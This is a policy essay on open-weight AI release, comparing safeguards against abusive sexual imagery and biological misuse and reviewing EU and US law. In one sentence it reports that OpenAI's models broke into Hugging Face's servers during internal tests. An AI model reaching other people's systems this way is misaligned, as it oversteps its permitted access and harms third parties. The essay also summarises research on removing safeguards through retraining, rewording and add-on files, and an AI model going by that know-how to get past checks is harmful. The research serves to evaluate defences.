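Misuse that spreads by imitation will grow during the delay. If it starts at 1,000 cases a day and rises by 20 per cent a day, the total after 14 days is about 59,000 cases, of which about 38,000 come in the last 5 days. If discovery takes the first 9 days and correction takes the last 5, more of the harm happens during correction, even though it takes less time.

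If a release creates a 0.5 per cent chance each year of a catastrophic attack, the chance of two years without an attack is 0.995 × 0.995, or about 99 per cent. If the release created no risk, that chance would be 100 per cent, so two years without an attack barely help to distinguish the two cases. Someone who began by thinking them equally likely should lower the probability that the risk is real only from 50 to 49.7 per cent.

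The chance of seeing no attack would take about 138 years to fall to one half and almost 600 years to fall to 5 per cent. A developer's two safe years are therefore almost no evidence against such a risk. But for an image tool with 1,000 visible misuses a day, a single day without any would be strong evidence that something had changed.

### What a staged release can reveal

A staged release works best for misuse that is frequent and visible, provided each stage lasts long enough for someone to notice the misuse. A brief trial of Grok's editor would probably have revealed the problem, since the misuse was obvious within two days of launch. X instead opened the feature widely first and later limited it to paying users.

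Whether a trial reveals misuse depends on the number of users as well as the trial's length. Suppose one user in 10,000 misuses a model each month. A month's trial with 1,000 users then has about a 90 per cent chance of showing no misuse, while a release to a million users would lead to about 100 cases a month. If the developer has vetted the trial users, the trial is even less informative, because vetting is meant to exclude the people most likely to cause harm.

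Releasing a model as a hosted service first also gives limited information about what people will do with its weights. A reviewer who treated the hosted release of DALL-E 2 as a successful first stage for open weights would have been badly wrong about Stable Diffusion a few months later. To learn about open weights, the developer itself has to remove the filters and retrain the model.

A reviewer can learn almost nothing about the risk of a rare catastrophe from the absence of attacks during a stage of any practical length. But near-misses should be more common and could give an earlier warning. Suppose there are 20 failed attempts for every successful attack, and the police discover all of them. If the risk of a successful attack is 0.5 per cent a year, the chance of two years without a failed attempt is about 82 per cent. With 100 failed attempts for every success, that chance drops to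 about 37 per cent, so two years without one would be meaningful evidence that the risk is lower.

This reply is sound but incomplete. Nobody knows the ratio for AI-assisted biological attacks, and the police will not discover every attempt. For those they do discover, they also have to learn whether the person used AI, and which model. If they find one failed attempt in ten, a true ratio of 100 is no more informative than a ratio of 10 would be if they found every attempt.

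Usage monitoring is more dependable while the developer hosts the model. The developer can count blocked requests, look for accounts that keep rewording them, and find out quickly when someone defeats a safeguard. Amazon's researchers got around Fable 5's protections within three days of its release, so it didn't take an attack to reveal the weakness. Monitoring signals are hard to interpret, because most people who ask about dangerous viruses are probably students or scientists. A careful attacker may also avoid a service that keeps records and use a downloaded model instead.

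A developer should therefore gather what evidence it can from monitoring before it publishes the weights. It should also decide in advance which findings would stop publication, such as a bypass it cannot fix or a retrained copy that gives novices substantial help with a pathogen. It should not treat months without a known attack as a reason to publish.

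## Which safeguards reduce which harm

A developer that finds a dangerous ability before release can try to remove it, train the model not to use it, or control who can use the model. On a hosted service, most of these measures work to some degree against both abusive images and biological misuse. After an open release, only the changes made to the model itself remain. Of these, data filtering (removing selected material before training) has the best record.

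| Measure | Intimate and abusive images | Catastrophic misuse | After open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Reduces sexual use, but the model can still combine ordinary concepts | Removes specialist knowledge, but the model can use a text that someone supplies | Stays in the weights; further training can reverse it |
| Concept removal after training | Suppresses sexual content, unreliably | Suppresses dangerous topics, and can stop the model using supplied texts | Stays in the weights; usually easier to reverse than filtering |
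| Refusal training | Blocks open requests; cannot establish consent | Blocks open requests; disguised ones may succeed | Stays in the weights; easy to reverse |
| Service-layer filters | Can block sexual edits of any real person | Can block dangerous questions, along with some research | Gone, unless a new host adds its own |
| Identity checks | Deter people who fear being traced | Can separate researchers from strangers | Gone |
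| Moderation by hosting sites | Makes specialised models harder to find | Does little, since an attacker needs one copy | Affects public copies only |

### Filtering biological text

A model that never learned something has no hidden knowledge of it for an attacker to recover. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* by training 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one model on the full text and the others on filtered versions.

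The filter had two stages. First, software checked every document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen", and passed the roughly 92 per cent that contained fewer than two of them. Then a small language model classified the rest by whether they concerned dangerous biology. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document the blocklist had flagged, which was 8.42 per cent of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36 per cent in a shorter final phase. A milder version used both stages in the final phase and removed 4.96 per cent of documents there. The two-stage filter used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training.

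The researchers measured knowledge with a public multiple-choice test on harmless facts related to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on this test, when guessing should score 25, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model could not compare the options, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. They saw no loss of ability outside biology, though they warn that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests miss.

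The filtered models also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as models protected by other methods. Ordinary further training on encyclopedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid the main rival method. Many companies adapt open models for innocent purposes, so a safeguard is of little use if that kind of training removes it.

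O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a large amount of training in absolute terms. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that someone with suitable data could reverse the protection for less than $100 of computing time. Getting the data may be harder. The dataset and tests that O'Brien and colleagues used cost their makers more than $200,000, and genuinely dangerous data should be harder to assemble. Nobody has measured how good the data would have to be, so the size of this obstacle is unknown.

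Filtering also fails when the user supplies the missing information. The filtered models answered well when given a passage containing the answer. Someone who has already found the right passage needs the model less, but a model with a search tool could find it for a user who hasn't.

### Later work on filtering

Filtering whole documents discards useful text, because a page of ordinary biology may contain only two dangerous sentences. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping the rest of biology. For the same loss of medical knowledge, models kept more of their other biology knowledge with token filtering than with document filtering.

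Both methods also worked better on larger models. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained without medical tokens was about as good at predicting medical text as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. For document filtering, the figure was about one thirtieth. This trend is encouraging, but the largest models now published are hundreds of times bigger, and nobody has run a comparable public experiment at that scale.

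In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also used some of the removed documents during training, periodically adjusting the model to make it worse at predicting medical text. At about 1 billion parameters, this model needed 20 times as much medical text as one trained only with filtering before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

Although the multiple is large, both amounts are small. The filtered model needed about 100,000 tokens and the suppressed one 2.09 million, which is only about 0.01 per cent of the text used to train it. These figures are not directly comparable with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because predicting medical text is a different test from answering questions about weapons. Both methods also did some damage to neighbouring subjects. Compared with an unfiltered model, the error on biology questions rose by 0.59 with suppression and 0.44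 with filtering alone, while the error on medical questions rose by 4.09 and 1.27. Most of the extra damage therefore fell on medicine, as the researchers intended, but in a real release medicine is one of the subjects a developer would want to protect.

The least encouraging follow-up concerns protein language models, which learn from protein sequences and are usually published with open weights. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. The models became worse at predictions about viruses and stayed about as good at everything else, but most of the loss came from a single family of viruses, and the filter made almost no difference for some other families. Further training on the removed sequences restored the lost performance and cost about $80 even for the largest model. A shortage of data might slow an attacker retraining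 a text model, but it is much less of an obstacle here because the protein sequences came from a public database.

Filtering therefore seems worth doing in any open language model that could otherwise help with weapons. It takes few resources and should stop people who do not know how to retrain a model from getting that help. But filtering does not justify publishing a model that would be too dangerous without it.

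A developer may also want to keep sensitive knowledge available to people who need it, such as vaccine researchers. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes how to store a model's knowledge of each sensitive subject, such as virology, in a separate module. The developer could publish the model without that module and host the full version for vetted laboratories. In tests on models of up to 5 billion parameters, with only half of the training data labeled, this method isolated the sensitive knowledge better than data filtering did. For hosted models, O'Brien and colleagues suggest the simpler method of filtering the training data and giving only trusted users access to a database of the missing material.

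### Filtering sexual images

For images, the best evidence comes from Stability AI's choices. Its next main model after the filtered Stable Diffusion 2.0 was SDXL. Kamachee and colleagues think the company went back to training on sexual images for SDXL, although the model's technical report does not say so. SDXL has 19,015 sexual versions on Civitai, or 0.69 for every non-sexual one, compared with 0.20 for the filtered model and 0.49 for the generation before the filter. If Kamachee and colleagues are right about the training data, this ratio fell when Stability AI added the filter and rose when the company removed it, which makes it more likely that the filter caused the change.

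Preventing CSAM is harder because an image generator can combine things that appeared only separately in its training data. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trained a generator on images of blond people and images of people wearing glasses, with no blond person in glasses among them, and it still produced blond people in glasses. A developer that wants to prevent CSAM therefore has to remove abusive images from the training data, along with either ordinary pictures of children or adult pornography.

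In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested removing images of children from training data. They compared more than 20 automatic detectors. The best one found 93.9 per cent of the images that showed a child, but it also wrongly flagged 35 per cent of the images that did not. In a dataset of billions of images, missing 6 per cent of those that show children leaves millions of them in the data.

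The researchers then trained generators on filtered and unfiltered data, and asked human raters whether the models could still produce a picture of a child wearing glasses, a legal stand-in for abuse material. With the filter, a user needed at most 12 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of getting such a picture, though the children looked at least six years older than those from the unfiltered model. Further training undid most of the filter's protection, and a separate experiment suggested this would happen even if the filter had caught every image. Filtering also had side effects, such as making playgrounds harder to generate for models trained on one of the two datasets. Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering out images of children gives limited protection to hosted models and none to open ones.

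That conclusion is compatible with the success of Stable Diffusion 2.0 because the two studies measured different things. Creţu and colleagues asked whether a determined person could get past the filter, while Kamachee and colleagues counted what large numbers of people did in practice. Even if a determined person can get past a filter, it can still prevent a great deal of abuse.

A filter stops the least skilled people first. If it stops nine in ten of the people who would misuse a model, it cuts the expected harm by less than 90 per cent when the remaining tenth are more dangerous than the rest. Kamachee and colleagues note that many of those who make fake intimate images are minors with little technical skill, so stopping them prevents much of the harm. Among people who want to build a biological weapon, the one in ten who gets past the filter may be the only one who could have built it.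 Organised CSAM offenders are also more likely to get past a filter, because they share methods for getting around safeguards.

How well a filter works also depends on what it removes. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well against precise knowledge, which a model learns from a small share of its training documents, but badly against general tendencies such as toxic language. To make a nude picture, a model needs only general knowledge of what bodies look like, which it can learn from a vast number of images.

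Both kinds of filtering can still run in one process. Reflection used automated filtering to remove sexual content and unnecessary personal data from Beam's training data, and says it will later add detection tailored to individual harms. A developer can use the same software and staff for both, but it needs a separate detector for each harm and must decide for each how much useful material it is willing to lose.

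### Consent and medicine

Any filter that removes dangerous material also removes some useful material. In biology, the same facts about a virus may help someone make a vaccine or a weapon. With sexual images, the overlap is almost complete, because a model needs the same or nearly the same capability to make a consensual nude as an abusive one. One person could ask for a nude image of herself, and another could ask for the same kind of image of a colleague who knows nothing about it. The requests differ only in whether the person shown has consented, and neither the model nor the image contains that information.

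A developer that wants to prevent NCII by changing the model therefore has to prevent consensual adult images too. Some developers will accept that, and many users would not miss the feature. But Kamachee and colleagues point out that some jurisdictions are likely to treat consensual nudification as protected speech, so a government may find it harder to require this change than a company would to make it voluntarily. The final image involves no such trade-off in the case of CSAM, because no child can consent to it, but the material used to make it includes lawful pictures.

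### Concept removal and refusals

Retraining a model from scratch is expensive, so a developer may prefer to change the finished one. Concept removal, also called machine unlearning, makes a trained model perform badly on a chosen subject. For sexual images, Kamachee and colleagues find that people can get around most current methods with carefully worded requests or further training. A few newer methods are harder to defeat. One made image generators resist up to 2,500 steps of further training on sexual content, while leaving them able to learn from harmless pictures.

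For text, Glarou and Jaggi tested a common concept-removal method on a model whose data they had already filtered. At about 1 billion parameters, it raised the amount of medical text needed to undo the protection by a factor of only 1.47, compared with 20 for suppression during training. O'Brien and colleagues had better results with circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal response to dangerous text. It stopped the model from using supplied passages, which filtering alone could not do. No combination of defences withstood every attack they tried, but these results are a good reason to add concept removal to filtering.

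The standard is higher for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). If a developer discovers abuse images in the training data after release, Kale and colleagues want a guarantee that those images no longer affect the model at all. Current concept-removal methods offer only a probability of this. Retraining without the images would provide the guarantee, but the developer may be unable to afford it or may be using a model that another company built.

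Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests but doesn't remove its ability to fulfil them. It suits harms that can be identified from the request alone. For example, a language model can decline to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, and an image editor can decline to undress anyone in a photograph. Neither can verify a user's plausible reason for asking, and people can often overcome the refusal by rewording the request or training the model further.

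Rathi and Radford found that models trained with token filtering to remove medical knowledge learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered models did. Some researchers had worried that filtering would make refusals worse, since a model might need to understand a dangerous subject to recognise it, and earlier studies of toxic language had found signs of this. Given the medical result, a developer can probably use both filtering and refusal training against dangerous biology without one weakening the other.

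### Filters and identity checks on hosted services

On a hosted service, the developer can avoid having to judge consent by blocking every sexual edit of a photograph of a real person. This also blocks people who want such edits of themselves, but the filter only has to detect nudity and a real person, which is much easier than detecting consent.

Filters are harder to build for CSAM than for other harms. An accurate filter requires examples of what offenders write and make, and most companies are not allowed to hold the images. Kale and colleagues recommend that companies share warning signs and abusive requests with one another through child-safety programmes.

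Identity checks vary in strength. OpenAI asked the first users of DALL-E 2 to register with a verified email address and say what they planned to do. This ties activity to an account but does little to prove who someone is. Checking identity documents would probably deter a schoolboy from making a fake nude image of a classmate, because the police could trace him, but it would not show whether the person in the picture had consented.

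For biology, a check on the user is more informative. Someone who works at a known vaccine laboratory has an obvious reason to ask about dangerous viruses, and the developer can confirm the job with the employer. Such checks can't rule out a malicious employee, but they can keep out most people without a professional need. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can check their customers even after a model's weights are public.

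### Why CSAM prevention may need new methods

In a July 2026 position paper, Kale, Portnoff and colleagues argue that much AI safety research assumes researchers may collect examples of a harm, train models on them and test whether a model can produce more. With CSAM, most of this is illegal, and looking at the material can traumatise researchers.

US law limits which organisations can build and test safeguards against AI-generated abuse images. Developers can get digital fingerprints of known images, but they generally cannot legally hold the images or train models on them. Reporting hotlines can legally hold the images and train detectors, but cannot test whether a model can generate new ones. The police can legally do all of this, but often lack the money or technical knowledge. By contrast, researchers who study malicious software can legally write examples and train models on them.

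One of the 15 open problems the paper lists is to design an image model that people can adapt to pictures of children or to adult content, but that stops working if anyone trains it on both. Researchers have built models that break when someone trains them for a forbidden task, but building them usually requires training on that task first, which the law prevents here. The paper therefore calls for methods that need no abusive material, such as Suriyakumar and colleagues' way of screening add-on files without generating a picture. It also asks governments to let vetted institutions test models under secure conditions.

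Kale and colleagues argue that neither applying existing methods more consistently nor changing the law would remove the need for new techniques. Developers do have much room to apply existing methods more consistently. Of the ten video-model developers that Kamachee and colleagues studied, only Alibaba mentioned filtering sexual content in its technical report, and it did so in one sentence. The British exemption for authorised testers may also solve much of the testing problem once it is in operation. But neither better practice nor legal testing would stop someone from retraining a published model at home, and Kale and colleagues consider resistance to such training one of the most urgent problems.

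Researchers working on safeguards against biological weapons also want resistant models, and they can use some of the same methods. They too face limits on what they can safely publish, but they can test safeguards on harmless stand-ins, such as medical knowledge, and on the real subject in controlled settings. They can therefore find out much sooner whether a safeguard works.

### Hosting sites and the services around abusive images

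In May 2026, Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for coded terms that people often use for abusive image models and found more than 29,000 results. A suspicious name doesn't prove that a model is abusive, so the true number is lower, but the sites still have a lot to check. Hugging Face had earlier left some models that broke its rules online for almost five months, despite repeated requests to remove them.

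According to Kale and colleagues, hosting sites mostly wait for someone to report a model. Some also block files that match a list of known abusive models. This catches exact copies, but a small change to the file defeats the match. A site that can't screen every upload could start with the files that many people download.

Removing models helps even though copies survive elsewhere. Kamachee and colleagues compare it with measures against film and music piracy. In one study, removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 per cent, although determined users could still find the material. The comparison is imperfect, because a person who can't find a nudify tool has no legal substitute to buy, but it supports the idea that casual users give up when something becomes harder to find.

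Most casual users never visit a model-hosting site anyway. They use an app or website that somebody else has built, and that business depends on many other companies. Ding and colleagues mapped these dependencies from more than a hundred sources, including research, journalism and company policies. They identified 11 categories of technology with five roles:

- **Creation:** training datasets, AI models, and the apps and websites that put an interface on them.
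- **Distribution:** the channels where people share the images, from private messages to dedicated sites.
- **Discovery:** online communities that teach the methods, search engines, advertising platforms and app stores.
- **Infrastructure:** platforms that host models and code, and other essential service providers.
- **Payment:** the companies that process users' payments.

The map shows that a government can do a lot without acting on the model itself. Graphika, a research company cited by Kamachee and colleagues, counted more than 24 million visitors to the websites of 34 providers of AI-made intimate images in September 2023. These providers need a way for people to find them and a way to take payment. Payment processors helped push Civitai into banning models of real people. Even if an app runs an open model that its developer can no longer control, an app store can remove the app and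 a search engine can stop listing the website.

Ding and colleagues warn that when action targets one company at a time, users move to the next forum and app-makers reopen under a new name. They recommend studying how the categories depend on one another and what happens to the rest when a government or company acts on one. Even a well-coordinated effort would miss a person who has already downloaded a model and keeps the pictures to himself.

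A small group planning a biological attack doesn't need customers, so it could download a language model once, run it on its own or rented machines, and never deal with an app store, an advertiser or a payment processor for its AI tools. The companies best placed to notice the group are those that sell DNA, laboratory equipment and perhaps computing power, and almost none of them are involved in the trade in intimate images.

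## How laws treat the two kinds of harm

A law on AI needs a trigger, the fact that creates a legal duty for someone. In laws on catastrophic risk, the trigger is usually the computing power used to train a model or the model's capability in tests. In laws on intimate images, it is usually an output, such as a sexual picture of an identifiable person, or someone's conduct, such as publishing that picture.

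The European Union addresses both kinds of harm in one statute, the AI Act of 2024. The Act places duties on the developers of the largest models, and since 2 December 2026 it has also banned AI systems that make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) or child sexual abuse material (CSAM). American legislators have addressed the two kinds of harm in separate laws with different regulators.

### The EU's duties for the largest models

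The AI Act calls large-scale danger "systemic risk". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the definition, under which a systemic risk is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and significantly affects the EU market because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models.

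The definition refers to fundamental rights, but it probably doesn't cover intimate images. The risk has to be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and people make these images with Stable Diffusion 1.5, which dates from 2022. A lawyer could argue that a new video model makes the abuse so much worse that it creates a separate risk, though the definition fits a biological attack far better.

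Judging every model against that definition would be slow, so the Act uses computing power as a shortcut. It presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a computer performs. The European Commission can designate models below that threshold on other grounds, and a developer can try to rebut the presumption. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, the Commission generally treats a model that produces text, audio, images or video as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP.

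The image generators that people misuse most are far below the systemic-risk threshold. The model card for Stable Diffusion 1.x lists about 150,000 hours of training on Nvidia A100 chips. Even if every chip had run at its peak speed of 312 trillion operations a second, the total would be about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, one sixtieth of the threshold. Chips rarely approach peak speed in training, so the real total was probably lower.

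A developer above the threshold has to notify the Commission, evaluate the model (including by testing it as an attacker would), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation requirements, unless their model poses a systemic risk.

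The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Every company that signs its safety and security chapter has to assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over a model;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale.

An appendix lists further examples of risks for developers to consider, including CSAM and NCII. A developer therefore has to assess whether its model creates a systemic risk of that kind, but may conclude that it doesn't. xAI signed only this chapter of the Code, and none of the four risks on the compulsory list covers what people later did with Grok.

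The Act's rules on incidents do cover both kinds of harm. Its definition of a serious incident includes deaths, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The large-scale spread of intimate images could arguably qualify, so a developer might have to report a harm that it had never assessed as systemic.

Retraining is harder to regulate under the Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Removing a safeguard takes far less than that. The most intensive retraining attacks in *Deep Ignorance* used about 0.05 per cent as much text as the original training. Someone who removes a model's safeguards will therefore almost never take on the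 duties of the company that built it.

The Act also excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal tests, and lawyers could dispute whether tests that reach someone else's servers still count as internal.

### The ban on systems that make intimate images

The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the Act did not ban nudify tools. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) traces the ban to March 2026, when the EU's governments and the European Parliament each proposed one, two months after the Grok scandal. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). That text also postponed other parts of the Act, so the abstentions don't measure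 opposition to the ban.

For adults, the ban covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, made without that person's explicit consent to that particular use. For CSAM, there is no consent test, and the only exception is for people with a defence under national law. This could matter to authorised testers in a country that gives them one.

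Under the Act, a provider is a company that develops a system and offers it under its own name. A provider breaks the ban if the system's intended purpose is to make this material. The Act defines intended purpose by what the provider writes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A provider that advertises an app for undressing people therefore breaks the ban, whatever filters the app has.

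An operator can easily clean up its advertising, and many harmful tools, including Grok, are general-purpose products. For these, an authority can rely on the foreseeable-outcome limb of the ban, which has more conditions. It has to establish that:

1. the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functions make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" result;
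2. users can get that result without significant technical modification; and
3. the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that reliably prevent the misuse and correct any misuse that people observe or report.

The last condition gives a general-purpose provider a defence if it has good filters and one user finds a way past them, but the provider must also respond once it learns about the problem. Under this rule, xAI's slow and partial corrections in January 2026 would have counted against it separately from the weakness of its original filters.

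It is less clear how many of Grok's images would have been illegal, because many showed women in bikinis or other revealing clothes and the ban covers only intimate parts and sexually explicit activity. The Act's list of definitions includes neither term. The ban on intimate images of adults also excludes edits that do not increase the exposure of intimate parts or change the sexual activity shown, which sensibly protects someone who brightens a photograph. But a regulator may have to decide whether a nearly transparent swimsuit exposes intimate parts, and a company could set its filter to allow images that fall just short of the regulator's limit.

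The rule is narrower for deployers, the Act's term for people and organisations that use a system professionally. They break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making the material. A marketing agency whose image tool unexpectedly produces a nude would not break the ban.

The definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so the ban does not apply to a schoolboy who uses AI at home to make a fake nude image of a classmate. His case falls under national criminal law. A separate EU directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise making and then publicly sharing such images, but they have until June 2027 to write the directive into national law.

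The maximum fine for breaching the ban is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum for neglecting the systemic-risk duties. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, explains that the higher figure applies to large companies and the lower one to small and medium-sized companies. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €140 million. A nudify business with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €140,000, which it might treat as a business expense. For small operators, losing access to customers is probably the more serious penalty.

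### What counts as a reasonable safeguard

The foreseeable-outcome limb is open to the objection that the Act does not define "reasonable and adequate", so a company can't tell from the text how often its filter may fail before it owes a fine. The Commission published draft guidelines on 2 December, the day the ban began to apply, and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. Companies must already comply with the ban, although the guidelines may still change before they are final.

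If a statute listed the required safeguards, people would learn to get around them, and the law would take years to catch up. But a vague standard favours companies that can afford lawyers, and it may lead cautious developers to block harmless nude art or medical images.

The word "reliably" is particularly hard to apply. Suppose people try to make 200,000 illegal images a day on a large service, about the rate at which Grok produced sexualised images of women in January. A filter that stops 99 per cent of them lets through 2,000 a day. If a small app has 500 attempts a day and its filter stops 90 per cent, 50 get through. The large service produces forty times as many illegal images even though its filter is better. The guidelines would be much more useful if they specified whether an authority should consider the failure rate, the number of images or both.

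An authority could also publish a standard test, such as a fixed set of attempts to put consenting adults' faces into nude images. This would give companies a number to aim for, although they might then train their filters to pass that test and little else. Such a test would not work for CSAM in countries where generating it is illegal even for testers.

AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation based in Berlin and Zurich, anticipated part of this problem before legislators agreed the final text. In *Addition to the AI Act*, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) supported a ban, but only for systems without adequate safeguards. They argued that nobody can rule out every bypass, so a system that people can misuse only with considerable effort should stay legal. The final ban largely follows this approach. They also wanted apps to obtain consent from any real person shown in an edited image,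 except in art and satire, but legislators did not adopt this. A consent rule would have been much clearer than "reasonable and adequate", but an app has no good way to check that the person giving consent is the person in the photograph.

### Developers that publish only weights

The ban in Article 5 applies to AI systems, while the systemic-risk duties apply to models. A system is something a person can use, such as an app with a model inside it. The distinction is harder to draw because the Act does not define "AI model", as WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) points out.

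Recital 97 of the original Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, describes a model as a component that becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. Recitals are not binding on their own, but courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles.

On this reading, the ban does not apply to a developer that uploads only a file of weights, because the developer has not offered a system. A company that builds a nudify app on those weights has offered one and is responsible for it. The Act's open-source exemption does not protect that company, because the exemption expressly excludes any system that falls under Article 5. Whether the ban applies to an open release therefore depends on whether the release amounts to a system, not on its licence.

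Few developers publish only a model's weights, though. They usually include code for running the model, and often a public web demonstration. An authority could reasonably call that whole package a system. It could add that the foreseeable-outcome limb refers to training and architecture, which only the model's developer chooses. But if a court accepted this argument for weights alone, it would remove a distinction that much of the Act depends on, so the narrower reading is probably the safer prediction.

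The condition about significant technical modification raises a similar problem. Many people make images of a particular person by attaching a LoRA add-on to an ordinary image generator. Training the add-on takes some skill, but using someone else's may take only a download and a few clicks. If a court decides that this is not a significant modification, the provider of the ordinary generator could be liable. Otherwise, only the person who offers the adapted version could be.

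That person may not be covered either. The Act defines making a system available as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, even if free of charge. A hobbyist who uploads an add-on for fun may not be engaged in commercial activity, and the add-on alone may not be a system.

Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann would put liability on whoever removes a model's safeguards instead of on the developer of the underlying model. This is fair when removing them takes real work and the developer had taken reasonable precautions. It is much less convincing for a filter like the one that came with Stable Diffusion, which users could simply leave out. A rule that holds only the remover liable also depends on finding that person, who is often anonymous. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann do want safeguards in models as well as in apps, but Article 5 does not clearly require someone who publishes only weights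 to include them.

An open-weight image or video model can therefore fall outside both of the Act's sets of rules. Its training may have used too little computing power to trigger the systemic-risk duties, and its developer may not have offered a system. Kamachee and colleagues' evidence suggests that such models account for much of the abuse.

### The first days of enforcement

National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement of the ban. Cuatrecasas explains that the AI Office has exclusive power over most systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and over systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The Office would therefore handle a case about Grok on X, while a national authority would usually handle a nudify app that runs on someone else's open model.

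On the first day, the Commission also used a different law, the Digital Services Act, to send questions to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, the questions cover how they assess the spread of nudify apps and what they do to prevent it. Users find the apps through these companies, which, unlike many app-makers, have staff and assets in the EU.

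That afternoon, nine of the ten leading nudify sites were still online in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The article cites research that Green members of the European Parliament commissioned from the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation. The ten sites had more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, including over six million from the EU. The only site that seemed to have gone offline was governed by Estonian law.

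One day is too short to judge a ban, but the operators had known the date since July. Those who kept their sites up may have expected no enforcement. If the sites stay up over the next few months, blocking their payments and removing them from search results will matter more than the size of the fine.

### American laws on intimate images

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU ban. Its main federal law on the subject, the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, deals with what people do with an image. It makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, including a realistic AI-made one. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. The Act also criminalizes some threats to publish such images.

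Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' content have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces these requirements.

The Take It Down Act applies in the same way whether the offender used Grok, an offline copy of Stable Diffusion or Photoshop, so the police don't have to find out which model made an image, which they often can't do. But a platform's duty to remove an image begins only after the victim has found it, and making one without publishing or threatening to publish it is not an offence under the Act. The Act doesn't require model developers to test or filter anything. Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation have warned that people will send false requests to get lawful material removed, because a platform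 with 48 hours to decide has an incentive to delete before checking.

Minnesota's approach is closer to the EU's, with a law aimed at nudification services themselves. State senator Erin Maye Quade's 2025 bill would have forbidden the owner of a website or app to let users nudify pictures of identifiable people, with a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. Such a rule applies before anyone shares an image, and the victim doesn't have to find the image first.

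xAI has challenged Minnesota's nudification law in court. The case matters beyond one state because xAI offers a general-purpose chatbot, so it could affect how far American states can regulate image tools that also have many lawful uses.

Two legal scholars, Wayne Unger of Quinnipiac University and Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, had told the Associated Press in March 2025 that the bill was too broad and might not survive in court. One difficulty is the constitutional protection of free speech, since a ban on all nudification also forbids edits that the person shown has agreed to. Another is Section 230, a federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, though it is much less clear that it should protect a company whose own model generates the image.

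Adding the EU's safeguard defence might make a law of this kind easier to justify, because a company would know that it could keep offering a general-purpose tool if it took reasonable precautions. But the defence would also bring the same uncertainty about what is reasonable.

### The NTIA's size threshold

A US review of open-weight models once came close to covering both kinds of harm. In October 2023, President Biden ordered the NTIA to study powerful models with widely available weights. His order defined these models partly by size, with a minimum of tens of billions of parameters, and partly by whether they could seriously threaten security or public health.

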